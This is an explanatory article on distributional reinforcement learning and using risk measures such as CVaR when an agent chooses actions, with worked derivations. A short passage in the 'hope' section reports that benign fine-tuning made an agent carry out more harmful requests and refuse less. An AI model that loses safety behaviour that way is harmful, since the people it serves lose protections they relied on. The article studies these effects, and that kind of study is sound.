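# Applying risk measures at decision time with distributional value functions

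## What does it mean to put caution in the choice and not in the learned values?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to collect reward. Many agents learn a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow each action. An ordinary value function predicts only the average amount, while a distributional value function predicts the different amounts that might follow and how probable each one is. A designer can use a distributional value function to have the agent pick the action with the best average or the action whose bad outcomes are least bad, and can switch between the two without retraining.

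### Rewards, returns and values

At each step the agent observes a state, a description of its current situation, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. For a program that restocks a shop, the state might be the number of units on the shelf, the action the number to order, and the reward the day's profit. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point on. Designers usually discount it by multiplying the reward k steps after that point by γᵏ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 5, 0 and 10 give a return of 5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 13.1. Because chance affects what happens next, the same action in the same state can lead to different returns.

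A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard formulation before departing from it. In that formulation, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The value of an action is the average return the agent would get if it took that action now and followed its policy afterwards.

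Agents learn these values by checking one prediction against the next. Suppose a neural network predicts a value of 8 for some action. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 2, and arrives in a state where the best available action has a predicted value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the training target is the reward plus the discounted prediction, or 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the prediction moves from 8 towards 11. Q-learning repeats this step many times. The agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted value, but occasionally acts at random to explore.

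This procedure does not account for how widely the returns vary. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compares a guaranteed payoff of 100 with a coin flip that pays 0 or 200. An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between them, an attitude economists call risk-neutral. *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable reinforcement learning, warns that risk-neutral control may produce solutions that do well on average but are highly unreliable in practice.

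Still, it is often right to be risk-neutral. An agent that faces the same small gamble thousands of times can expect its wins and losses to average out, and it will almost certainly end up with less if it turns down every favourable gamble. Caution is easier to justify when the agent could not recover from a single bad outcome. Rawat's examples include a robot near a cliff and a firm facing bankruptcy.

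### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action, which returns 4 for certain, and a risky action, which returns −10 with probability 0.2 and 20 with probability 0.8. The risky action's mean return is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 20 = 14, so a risk-neutral agent always chooses it and gains an average of 10 more per choice than an agent that chooses the safe action.

To prefer safe, an agent needs a different rule for reducing each set of possible returns to one number. Such a rule is called a risk measure. A widely used one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes as the expected value of the worst α outcomes, where α is a fraction the designer sets. At α = 1, CVaR covers every outcome and equals the ordinary mean. At α = 0.2, it covers only the worst fifth, which for risky consists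 entirely of −10s.

| Action | Mean (α = 1) | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Risky | 14 | 8 | −10 |

The agent's preference flips at α = 0.375. For any α of 0.2 or more, the worst fraction α contains all of the −10s and makes up the rest with 20s, so the CVaR of risky is (0.2 × (−10) + (α − 0.2) × 20) / α, which simplifies to 20 − 6/α. At α = 0.375 this equals 4, the CVaR of safe. The agent takes safe below that setting and risky above it, even though its predictions for each action stay the same.

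An ordinary value function could not support this reversal because it stores only the expected return of each action. It would store 14 for risky and 4 for safe, and it would also store 14 for an action that always returned 14. The agent must have learned the return distribution, which is the probability of each possible return after each action. Quantile regression is one way to learn it. CVaR is one of a family of distortion risk measures, which average the possible returns with unequal weights.

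"Risk" here means only the randomness in the outcomes themselves, which the return distribution describes. Dabney and colleagues distinguish this from the agent's uncertainty about its own estimates, which the distribution does not describe. An agent that has tried risky three times has about an even chance of having won all three. If it did, it may predict a return of 20 with no possibility of loss. Even the most cautious setting of α would then rate risky at 20, because a risk measure can only account for outcomes in the predicted distribution.

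### Three places where caution can sit

A designer who wants an agent to act safely can change the reward or training objective, train the preference for safety into a network that selects actions directly, or change the rule the agent uses to choose actions from its predictions. All three can produce the same behaviour when the agent is first deployed, but they differ in what the learned numbers represent and in what later training could disturb.

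Suppose first that the designer makes a crude change to the reward, counting every unit of loss ten times. Risky now brings −100 with probability 0.2 and 20 with probability 0.8, for a mean of −4. The value function learns −4, and an agent that picks the highest value takes safe. Risky still returns 14 on average under the original rewards, so −4 doesn't predict its actual return. The learned value combines the prediction with the caution, and nobody can separate them from that number alone. If a later developer resumes training with the original rewards, the learned value rises back to 14 and the agent takes risky.

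Rewards are also poorly suited to expressing caution when an agent acts over many steps. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that the usual kind of reward, which depends on the current step and not on earlier history, cannot express any of the standard risk-averse utility functions. The intuition behind the proof is that, under such rewards, there is always an optimal policy that ignores the past. A cautious agent may need to consider the past, because a gamble that is tolerable when the agent already has 50 may be intolerable when it has nothing.

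Designers can instead leave the rewards alone and change the quantity that training maximises. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls this altering the optimisation criterion. Its examples are the CVaR of the total return and the expected value of a concave utility function, under which each further unit of return counts for less than the one before. In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model trained with a risk-averse objective earned a higher average reward on the least favourable prompts than any of the models it was compared with, including one given the ordinary version of the same training. Such an objective operates only during training, though its influence persists in what the network has learned.

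Often the network has learned a policy. A policy network takes in the state and outputs action probabilities directly, without comparing predicted returns. Language models that act as agents normally work this way. If such a network gives the safe action a probability of 0.95, its caution consists only of that tendency. No identifiable part of the network need contain the −10, the probability of 0.2 or the setting of α, and a designer may have nothing to inspect or adjust.

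Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, deliberately put caution into weights, following a proposal in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) to train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources. They wrote a short description of a risk-averse character, put it in the instructions of one copy of a language model, and trained a second copy to respond the same way without it. The description alone made all four models they tested cautious, but only while it stayed in the instructions, whereas the trained copies carried the disposition in their weights. The transfer worked far better in Google's Gemma models than in Alibaba's Qwen models. It also gave all four a stronger preference for immediate reward, which the researchers had not intended. Training can also make models cautious when nobody plans it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*,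 studied 50 language models and found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty systematically raised risk aversion.

The remaining place to put caution is the choice itself. Here the agent has a distributional critic, a learned function that predicts the return distribution for each state and action. For the risky action, it should predict a return of −10 with probability 0.2 and 20 with probability 0.8, however cautious the agent is meant to be. To act, a separate piece of the program computes each action's CVaR from these predictions at the chosen α and takes the action with the highest CVaR. The risk measure and its setting together make up the risk rule, which in the simplest case is a line of code and one constant.

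Dabney and colleagues built agents that choose this way. Their network takes a probability level as input and returns the corresponding quantile of the return distribution, so the agent can apply CVaR by using only levels between 0 and α. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) describes their work as using risk measures for action selection and lists it separately from methods that optimise the CVaR of the whole return.

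Rawat gives a small demonstration with a simulated shop, where stock runs from 0 to 15 units and the agent orders up to 5 at a time. Demand usually averages 3 units a period, but in one period in five it averages 10. Rawat trained a network to predict returns without building any caution into the training, then ran it under two rules, one that averaged over the whole predicted distribution and one that averaged over its lowest 5%. Across ten training runs, the average order was 3.21 units under the neutral rule and 2.99 under the cautious one. The weights were the same under both rules, so this modest difference came entirely from how the agent used its predictions.

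Putting caution in the choice has some practical advantages. Because the critic's outputs are meant as forecasts, a developer can check them against actual returns, which isn't possible when caution is built into the learned values and an action with an average return of 14 has a value of −4. Two users with different tolerance for loss can share one critic and set α differently. If the agent gives up too much average return, a designer can quickly raise α.

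### The hope

The larger attraction of putting caution in the choice is durability. Developers often keep training an agent for performance after building in a safety property, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a language model's safety behaviour. In one experiment in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), training on benign tasks made an agent more capable but also raised its rate of carrying out harmful requests by 38% and lowered its refusal rate by 24%. One explanation, from *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), is that updates for an unrelated task may at first avoid the safety-relevant directions in a network's weights, but this separation does not last as training continues.

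Keeping the risk rule outside the weights seems to avoid the problem. If further training changes only the critic's predictions, and the training algorithm never changes the constant α, then the agent should stay cautious however long training continues. Better predictions might even improve its caution, since the rule would use more accurate estimates of what can go wrong.

The agent's behaviour may still change, and sometimes it should. Suppose further experience shows that risky fails only one time in ten. The worst fifth of its returns is now half −10s and half 20s, with an average of 5, which is more than the certain 4. The agent therefore switches to risky under the same rule, with α still at 0.2. The hope is that after more training the agent will still rank its actions by the worst fifth of the returns it expects from them, whichever action that favours.

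## How does a value function learn a whole distribution of returns?

The quality of a risk rule's decisions is limited by the quality of the forecasts it uses. A distributional critic learns these forecasts much as Q-learning learns an average return, by comparing each prediction with the next one, but its predictions are whole distributions.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Ordinary value learning rests on the Bellman equation, under which the value of an action equals its average reward plus the discounted average value of whatever comes next. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, took the averages out of this equation. The result, which in various forms is almost as old as the original, is

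Z(s, a) =ᴰ R(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′)

Z(s, a) is the random return that follows action a in state s. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, S′ is the next state and A′ is the action that the policy takes there. Capital letters mark quantities that depend on chance. The sign =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, though they need not be equal on any one occasion. The randomness on the right side comes from the reward, the move to the next state, and the return from there on.

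Suppose an action gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state from which the return is either 0 or 20, with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the return from the action is either 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 or 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, again with equal probability. Ordinary Q-learning would use only the next state's average return of 10, so its training target would be 11, as in the previous section, even though the action never returns 11. Similarly, Bellemare and colleagues found that their Space Invaders agent predicted the low return from losing the game separately from the high return from surviving.

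The true distribution is not available during training, so the critic learns from its own prediction for the next state instead. Bellemare and colleagues describe this, in a phrase from Sutton and Barto's textbook, as learning "a guess from a guess". An arbitrary distribution can also take infinitely many numbers to describe, but a network outputs only a few. The main algorithms differ in how they compress the distribution.

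### Fixed bins with learned probabilities

Bellemare and colleagues' C51 algorithm represents each return distribution as probabilities over 51 fixed returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. The network learns the probability of each return.

The returns in a training target rarely land exactly on the bars. Suppose the critic gives some probability to a return of 4.4 from the next state, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. That return becomes 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96, which falls between the bars at 4.8 and 5.2. C51 gives 60% of that return's probability to 4.8, the nearer bar, and 40% to 5.2. After doing this for every bar, it trains the network to match the resulting chart using cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. The split keeps the average at 4.96 but spreads the probability out, and Dabney and colleagues note that C51 overestimates variance as a result.

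A designer must also choose the range in advance. C51 moves any return beyond the range to the nearest end, so a critic whose bars stop at −10 gives the same forecast for a loss of 10 as for a loss of 1,000. This is a serious defect if a cautious rule uses the forecast. Widening the range spaces the same number of bars further apart. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026) argue in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* that no single range suits every policy an agent passes through as it learns, and they train the network to adjust the endpoints. Their method matched a fixed range on most of their simulated control tasks and beat it on some.

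Their critic is a newer type, HL-Gauss, which uses bins like C51 but learns only the average return. It spreads that average over the bins and trains the network to reproduce the result, because networks often learn better from classification than from regression. The designer chooses the width of the spread, so it doesn't reflect how much returns vary. A critic with bins is therefore not necessarily distributional, and applying CVaR to an HL-Gauss output would be a mistake.

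### Fixed levels with learned quantiles

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) reversed the bar-chart approach by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. Its agent, QR-DQN, adds quantile regression to DQN, a 2015 agent that used a neural network to play Atari games by Q-learning. For each action, the QR-DQN network outputs N possible returns, each with probability 1/N. Training moves the i-th return towards the quantile at level (2i − 1)/(2N).

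With N = 5, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The risky action from the previous section returns −10 with probability 0.2 and 20 with probability 0.8, so the correct outputs are −10, 20, 20, 20 and 20. Their average is 14, the true mean.

The outputs can take any value, so the designer no longer has to guess a range. The designer still chooses N, which limits how rare an event the critic can represent. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues used N = 200, which puts the lowest level at 0.0025. A disaster with a probability of one in a thousand lies below that level, so it would not change the 200 correct outputs.

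### Why the loss settles on the quantile

To learn a quantile from samples, QR-DQN uses a loss that charges different rates for errors in the two directions. Let θ be the current estimate of the quantile at level τ, and let u be an observed return minus θ. The loss is

ρ(u) = τ × u if the estimate was too low (u ≥ 0)

ρ(u) = (1 − τ) × |u| if the estimate was too high (u < 0)

At τ = 0.1, the quantile regression loss weights overestimates by 0.9 and underestimates by 0.1. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) and Rawat both assign the weights this way. One sentence in the QR-DQN paper swaps them, but the formula beside it is correct.

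To find where the estimate comes to rest, raise θ by a tiny amount ε. Each return above θ is now closer, which saves τε. Each return below θ is now further away, which adds (1 − τ)ε. If F(θ) is the probability that the return falls below θ, the expected loss changes by

(1 − τ) × ε × F(θ) − τ × ε × (1 − F(θ)) = ε × (F(θ) − τ)

When F(θ) is smaller than τ, this change is negative, so raising the estimate reduces the loss. When F(θ) is larger than τ, lowering the estimate reduces the loss. The loss is therefore smallest where F(θ) = τ, which defines the τ-quantile. At τ = 0.1, this happens when 10% of returns lie below the estimate and 90% above, because the weighted shares are then equal (0.9 × 10% = 0.1 × 90%).

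For the risky action at τ = 0.1, for example, an estimate of −10 has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4. The expected loss is 4.8 for an estimate of 14, the mean, and 5.4 for an estimate of 20. It also rises below −10, reaching 2.5 for an estimate of −11.

The nine-to-one penalty on overestimates trains the network to locate one point of the distribution accurately, the quantile at level 0.1. The loss also penalises estimates that are too low, and it contains no term for boldness or caution. The same network learns the quantile at level 0.9 with the weights reversed. An agent that will act on the average return and an agent that will act on the worst tenth of returns can therefore train on the same loss. The designer's risk preference can still affect training, because the training target has to assume some next action, and in the 2018 design for implicit quantile networks the risk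 rule picks that action.

### A small update by hand

For a single sample, a gradient descent step on this loss raises the estimate by the step size times τ if the target return is above it, and lowers the estimate by the step size times (1 − τ) if the target is below it.

Suppose the critic's estimate for level 0.1 is 5 for the action that returns 2 or 20 with equal probability. With a step size of 0.5, a target of 20 raises the estimate by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, to 5.05. A target of 2 lowers it by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, to 4.55. The two targets are equally common, so the estimate falls by 0.2 per update on average until it reaches 2, below which every target would raise it again. An estimate for level 0.9 that also starts at 5 and learns from the same experience rises by 0.2 per update on average until it reaches 20, so the two estimates together cover both outcomes.

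The size of each step depends on which side of the estimate the target falls, not on how far away it is. A target of −400 would move the estimate no further than a target of 2. Only quantiles at still lower levels can show how bad the bad outcomes are, and only if the network has outputs at those levels.

### Smoothing and pairwise errors

The quantile loss has a sharp corner at zero, and neural networks train more easily on smooth losses. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues therefore also tried a version based on the Huber loss, which is u²/2 when the size of the error u is at most a threshold κ, and κ × (|u| − κ/2) when it is larger. Multiplying this by τ for underestimates and by 1 − τ for overestimates gives the quantile Huber loss. With κ = 1, the median score on Atari games was 211% of the human score, against 199% without smoothing.

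The smoothing slightly changes what the network learns. For the action that returns 2 or 20, the estimate at level 0.1 now settles at about 2.11, where 0.9 × 0.11 balances 0.1 × 1. The shift is trivial when the returns are this far apart, but it would matter if they all lay within a unit of one another, because the loss would then be an asymmetric squared error throughout and the estimates would no longer settle at quantiles. Scaling rewards down to small fractions may therefore make the critic understate the spread of outcomes.

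A real update also uses more than one target. Each of the next state's N predicted quantiles, discounted and added to the reward, is a possible return and serves as a target. QR-DQN compares every target with each of the N current estimates, which gives 40,000 errors per transition when N = 200. It averages the loss over the targets and sums it over the estimates. QR-DQN takes the next state's quantiles from the action with the highest mean.

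### A network that takes any level

Dabney and colleagues' implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the level τ as an input, so it needs no fixed list of levels. The precision of the forecast then depends on the network's size and the amount of training, and no longer on the number of outputs.

A single number between 0 and 1 is a poor input for a neural network, and early experiments that fed in τ through a simple linear layer did not perform well. IQN instead computes 64 cosines, cos(πτ), cos(2πτ) and so on up to cos(64πτ). The slow waves distinguish low levels from high ones, and the fast waves distinguish levels that are close together. A learned layer converts the cosines into a list of numbers, one for each feature that the network has extracted from the game screen. The network multiplies each number by its feature, and its final layers convert the products into one return for each action.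 The published formula starts the cosines at 0 × πτ, which always gives 1. According to a comment in the code of PFRL, an open-source library of reinforcement learning agents, they should start at 1 × πτ. The comment cites personal communication.

For each training transition, the algorithm draws N random levels for the current prediction and N′ for the next state, and applies the quantile Huber loss to all N × N′ pairs. PFRL's code gives N = N′ = 64 for the paper's experiments. Dabney and colleagues tried 1, 8, 32 and 64 on six games and found that larger numbers sped up early learning, while 8 of each captured most of the long-term benefit. To choose an action, the agent draws K = 32 more random levels and averages the returns at them. The results did not seem sensitive to K. Because the levels are random, the agent can make different choices in the same state when two actions have similar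 averages. PFRL offers evenly spaced levels to avoid this.

### Chance and ignorance

The return distribution describes chance in the environment, not the critic's uncertainty about its estimates. A critic trained on ten thousand fair coin flips should still predict a wide spread, even though it has nothing left to learn. If an action always returns 7, more training should shrink the predicted spread towards zero.

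Chance here also includes anything the agent cannot observe. Atari games are almost entirely deterministic, yet C51's predictions for them were often close to bell curves. In Pong, the exact timing of a reward depends on internal registers that do not appear on the screen, and the critic predicted two separate outcomes. Approximation errors and changes in the agent's policy during training add more spread. Bellemare and colleagues suspected that the bell curves came from the way C51 redistributes probability between bars. A risk rule responds in the same way to real hazard, missing information and side effects of the method, because the learned spread mixes all three.

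Measuring the critic's own uncertainty requires something beyond the return distribution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* (2026) trains several quantile critics and uses the disagreement between them, rather than the spread within any one of them, to decide where to collect data. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which applies an IQN critic to the control of power networks, estimates the critic's uncertainty separately with Bayesian critics and includes a fallback in its control algorithm.

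### When the learning converges

The strongest guarantees apply when the policy stays fixed and the critic only has to predict its returns. Bellemare and colleagues proved that applying the distributional Bellman equation once to every state and action is then a contraction, meaning that it reduces the Wasserstein distance between any two sets of predictions to at most γ times its previous value. This distance compares two distributions quantile by quantile. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 10 is at most 9 after one round and below 1 after 22, so the predictions approach the true return distribution from any starting point.

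Storing only N quantiles adds a rounding step to each update. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues proved that the update and rounding together are still a contraction when the distance between two distributions is measured as their largest gap at any quantile level. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single set of quantiles, which approximates the true distribution. In the IQN paper, Dabney and colleagues left open whether this result extends to a network that takes any quantile level as input. Rawat writes that IQN inherits the guarantee, but the IQN paper does not claim this.

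These proofs apply to exact updates, but an agent learns from samples. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) noted that C51 was introduced without any guarantee for sample-based learning. Researchers have since proved convergence for both the bar-chart and the quantile methods, according to the review of earlier work in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026).

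Cheng and Zhang study how the error in the estimated quantiles falls as the number of samples n grows, for a fixed policy in an environment with finitely many states. Averaged over all quantile levels, the error falls in proportion to 1/√n regardless of how many quantiles the critic has, so four times the data halves it. The extreme quantiles are less stable. If the most extreme rewards are rare enough, error measures that emphasise the largest gaps get worse as the number of quantiles increases. CVaR with a small α uses only the lowest levels, so a cautious agent may rely on the critic's least accurate estimates even when the critic is accurate overall.

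Guarantees weaken further when the agent is also improving its policy, which researchers call control. The average of each predicted distribution still converges to the best achievable value, but the full distribution may not converge. In an example from Bellemare and colleagues, the agent chooses between an action that always returns 0 and a gamble that returns 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability. The gamble is better on average by 0.01. If the critic underestimates the gamble by 0.02, the training target uses the certain action instead, and the predicted distribution one step earlier changes from a gamble to a sure 0, which turns an error of 0.02 into an error of 1.

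If the two averages are exactly equal, the target can alternate between the actions forever. *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) summarises that convergence does hold when there is only one optimal policy. Near-ties are harmless if the agent only maximises the average, since either action will do, but they matter a great deal under a risk rule, which can value a sure 0 very differently from an even gamble. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) note in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that actions can also tie under risk-sensitive objectives, leaving more than one optimal distribution, so changing the objective does not remove the problem.

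### Atari scores and present-day use

Distributional critics became popular because they raised average scores. The usual test was a set of 57 Atari games, with scores scaled so that random play counts as 0% and a human reference player as 100%. The IQN paper reports these results:

| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 228% | 1 |
| C51 | 178% | 701% | 1 |
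| QR-DQN | 193% | 864% | 3 |
| IQN | 218% | 1,019% | 5 |
| Rainbow | 230% | 1,189% | 2 |

Rainbow combines C51 with several other improvements to DQN, so IQN came close to it with a much simpler design. The QR-DQN paper reports 211% rather than the 193% here, which suggests how much such scores depend on the particular runs. Later agents have since surpassed all of these results. In *Beyond the Rainbow*'s comparison, for instance, a later agent scored 18,999 on the game Alien, where Rainbow scored 3,610.

 

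That agent, BTR, comes from *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), whose aim was high performance on a desktop computer.

Every agent in the table chose its actions by the mean of the predicted distribution, though Dabney and colleagues also tried cautious rules on six games. It is a little surprising, then, that learning the rest of the distribution helped. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that it makes learning more stable, partly because the network no longer has to track an average that jumps whenever the policy changes, and partly because predicting many things at once gives it more useful features. The second explanation does not easily account for one result. IQN trained with a single level on each side, which leaves one prediction per update as in DQN, still scored about three times as much as DQN in the long run. The scores measure average return, so they show that a designer can have the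 distribution without giving up performance, but not whether its lower tail is accurate.

Distributional critics are now common in robot learning. FastTD3, which trains controllers in many simulations at once, uses a C51 critic. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) credits this critic with making training targets less noisy. *FastDSAC* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, criticizes C51 because the right range for its bins changes with the scale of the rewards. A second 2026 paper on the FastDSAC method, also titled *FastDSAC*, uses a critic that predicts a bell curve of returns for each action and trains the controller only on the mean. *Flow-based Policy With Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses quantiles to guide a policy that can represent complex movements.

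*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from Physical Intelligence that made espresso for 13 hours without interruption and folded laundry in unfamiliar homes. Its value function predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds, as a distribution over 201 bins. It learns from the recorded outcomes of whole attempts rather than from its own next prediction. The training procedure then reduces each distribution to its mean and uses the mean to label which recorded actions were better than expected. The value function takes in the camera images and the instruction but not a candidate action, so applying CVaR to it would not be enough to rank the robot's options.

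The power-network controller in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* likewise trains its policy on the expected return, with penalties for breaking operating limits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* is an exception among these recent systems because its objective concerns the quantiles. In most of the others, the critic learns the distribution, but the agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

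## How is a return distribution turned into a cautious choice?

To rank its actions, an agent has to combine each action's predicted quantiles into one score. Weighting the quantiles equally gives the mean. A designer can make the score cautious by treating large losses as worse than they are, or bad outcomes as more likely than they are.

### Bending outcomes and bending probabilities

Expected utility theory converts each return z into a utility U(z) and averages the utilities using the true probabilities. If U is concave, a loss lowers the average by more than an equal gain raises it, so the agent is risk-averse.

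*The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) transforms the probabilities and leaves the returns unchanged, the reverse of expected utility. EconPort's *The Dual Theory* describes the resulting score as "non-linear in probabilities and linear in payoffs". One attraction of the theory is that a person can dislike uncertainty without also valuing each extra pound less than the one before, whereas expected utility ties these two attitudes together.

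The bending works on cumulative probabilities. Line up an action's possible returns from worst to best, and let u run from 0 to 1 along the line. A weighting function w assigns a new cumulative probability w(u) to each u. It starts at w(0) = 0, ends at w(1) = 1 and never decreases. The score is

∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) dw(u)

where F⁻¹(u) is the quantile at level u. Each return counts in proportion to how much w rises over its stretch of the line. This is a distortion risk measure. *Distortion risk measures of step-weighted distribution* (2026) credits the family to the actuary Shaun Wang, who built it on Yaari's idea, and notes that w must not depend on the gamble, so an agent applies the same w to every action. If w(u) = u, the score is the mean.

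In the running example, the risky action returns −10 with probability 0.2 and 20 otherwise. The −10 covers the quantiles from 0 to 0.2, so its new weight is w(0.2), and the action's score is 20 − 30 × w(0.2). The safe action scores 4 under any w. The agent therefore chooses the safe action when w(0.2) exceeds 16/30, or about 0.53, which means treating a one-in-five loss as slightly more likely than not. A concave w makes the agent cautious because it rises steeply at first, which gives extra weight to the low quantiles.

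Yaari's theory differs from expected utility in one axiom. Suppose an agent prefers gamble A to gamble B. Under expected utility, it must also prefer a coin flip between A and a third gamble C to one between B and C. Yaari instead requires the preference to hold when A's and B's payments are each averaged with C's, quantile by quantile. A distortion score always satisfies Yaari's axiom because it is a weighted sum of quantiles, but it can violate the coin-flip axiom, which matters if an agent can reflect on its own rule.

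### The main weighting functions

Dabney and colleagues tried four families of distortion in their implicit quantile network (IQN), three of which can make an agent consistently cautious. The table gives their weighting functions and the scores they assign to the risky action. Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

| Rule | Weighting function w(u) | Setting | Weight on −10 | Score of risky |
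|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | u/α, up to a maximum of 1 | α = 0.2 | 1 | −10 |
| Wang | Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − η) | η = −0.75 | 0.46 | 6.1 |
| Power | 1 − (1 − u)^(1 − η) | η = −2 | 0.49 | 5.4 |

For CVaR, w rises in a straight line to 1 at α and then stays flat, so returns above the worst fraction α get no weight. When α is at least 0.2, the weight on −10 is 0.2/α. This gives the same score as before, 20 − 6/α, and the choice again flips at α = 0.375.

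Wang's rule converts a cumulative probability into a position on the bell curve, shifts that position and converts it back. For example, an upward shift of 0.75 standard deviations moves a probability of 0.2 from 0.84 standard deviations below the middle to 0.09 below, where the cumulative probability is 0.46. If an action's returns follow a bell curve, this shift subtracts 0.75 standard deviations from their mean.

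The power rule is also easy to interpret when η is a negative whole number. At η = −2, it scores an action by the average of the worst result in three independent tries. The weight on −10 is therefore 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, the chance of losing at least once in three tries. The formula in the table applies only to negative η, because Dabney and colleagues use a different one for positive η, which makes an agent bold.

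Their fourth family imitates people. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) found a fourfold pattern in human choices. People avoid risk when they face likely gains or unlikely losses, and seek it when they face likely losses or unlikely gains. Buying both insurance and lottery tickets fits the pattern, since each gives a rare event more weight than its probability warrants. Their cumulative prospect theory bends both outcomes and probabilities, and Dabney and colleagues borrow only the curve for probabilities:

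w(u) = u^η / (u^η + (1 − u)^η)^(1/η)

At η = 0.71, a value from an experiment on human subjects, the curve is steep at both ends, so the best and worst returns both gain weight. The −10 return gets a weight of 0.25, and the risky action scores 12.4. No value of η raises the weight on a one-in-five loss above about 0.26, so an agent using this curve would never refuse the gamble.

Exponential utility uses the same quantiles but transforms the returns themselves. The agent replaces each predicted return z with exp(−λz), where λ is the degree of caution, and averages the results with equal weights. It then takes the logarithm of the average and divides by −λ to convert it back into units of return. The result is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that the agent would value as highly as the gamble. For the risky action at λ = 0.1, the average is 0.2 × e¹ + 0.8 × e⁻² = 0.652, and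 the certainty equivalent is −ln(0.652)/0.1, or about 4.3, so the agent narrowly prefers the gamble to a guaranteed return of 4.

### Choosing by sampled levels

An IQN agent never has to compute the integral. It can get the same score by changing which quantiles it looks up:

1. Draw K levels τ at random between 0 and 1.
2. Pass each level through a sampling map β, which moves it up or down.
3. Have the network predict each action's return at the mapped levels.
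4. Average those returns for each action.
5. Take the action with the highest average.

For CVaR, the map is β(τ) = ατ, which rescales every level to between 0 and α. At α = 0.2, every lookup for the risky action returns −10, so the agent takes the safe one. With a fixed-quantile critic such as QR-DQN, the agent doesn't need to sample because it can weight the critic's outputs directly.

Sampling noise matters most when two actions have similar scores. At α = 0.5, the exact CVaR of the risky action is 8, so the agent should take it. With K = 32, each lookup has a 40% chance of returning −10. In about 5% of decisions, the average falls below the safe action's score of 4, and the agent takes the safe action by mistake. Rare disasters cause a more serious problem. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe and α is 0.2, all 32 levels miss the catastrophe in about 85% of decisions,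 even if the critic predicts it perfectly. Thirty-two evenly spaced levels would miss it every time unless the lowest one fell below 0.001. Accounting for rare events reliably requires many more lookups, or lookups concentrated at the bottom of the distribution.

### The sampling map is the inverse of the weighting function

The IQN paper gives two expressions for the score that generally differ, which can mislead anyone implementing these rules from it. Dabney and colleagues define the score as the average of the quantiles at levels β(τ), with τ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then write that it equals ∫F⁻¹(τ) dβ(τ), which treats β as a weighting function. Substituting u = β(τ) in the definition instead gives ∫F⁻¹(u) dβ⁻¹(u), so the weighting function is the inverse of the sampling map β.

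For CVaR at α = 0.2, using ατ as a sampling map gives the risky action its correct score of −10. If ατ is used as a weighting function instead, it rises at a constant rate of 0.2, so each action's score is 0.2 times its mean, or 2.8 for the risky action and 0.8 for the safe one. An agent using such scores would be risk-neutral at every α. The correct weighting function is the inverse, u/α up to a maximum of 1. The published algorithm computes CVaR correctly because it uses ατ as a sampling map.

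Inverting Wang's rule reverses the sign of its setting. Dabney and colleagues use the map Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η) and call negative settings risk-averse. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on inferring rewards from behaviour, gives the same formula but calls positive settings risk-averse, which is correct if the formula weights probabilities. Using 0.75, a risk-averse setting under that convention, in IQN's sampling code would make the agent score the risky action at 18.3, above its mean of 14.

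Taking the inverse also turns a concave curve into a convex one. Dabney and colleagues' statement that "concavity corresponds to risk-averse" policies therefore applies to weighting functions. Their cautious sampling maps for Wang and power are convex, which keeps most of the sampled levels low.

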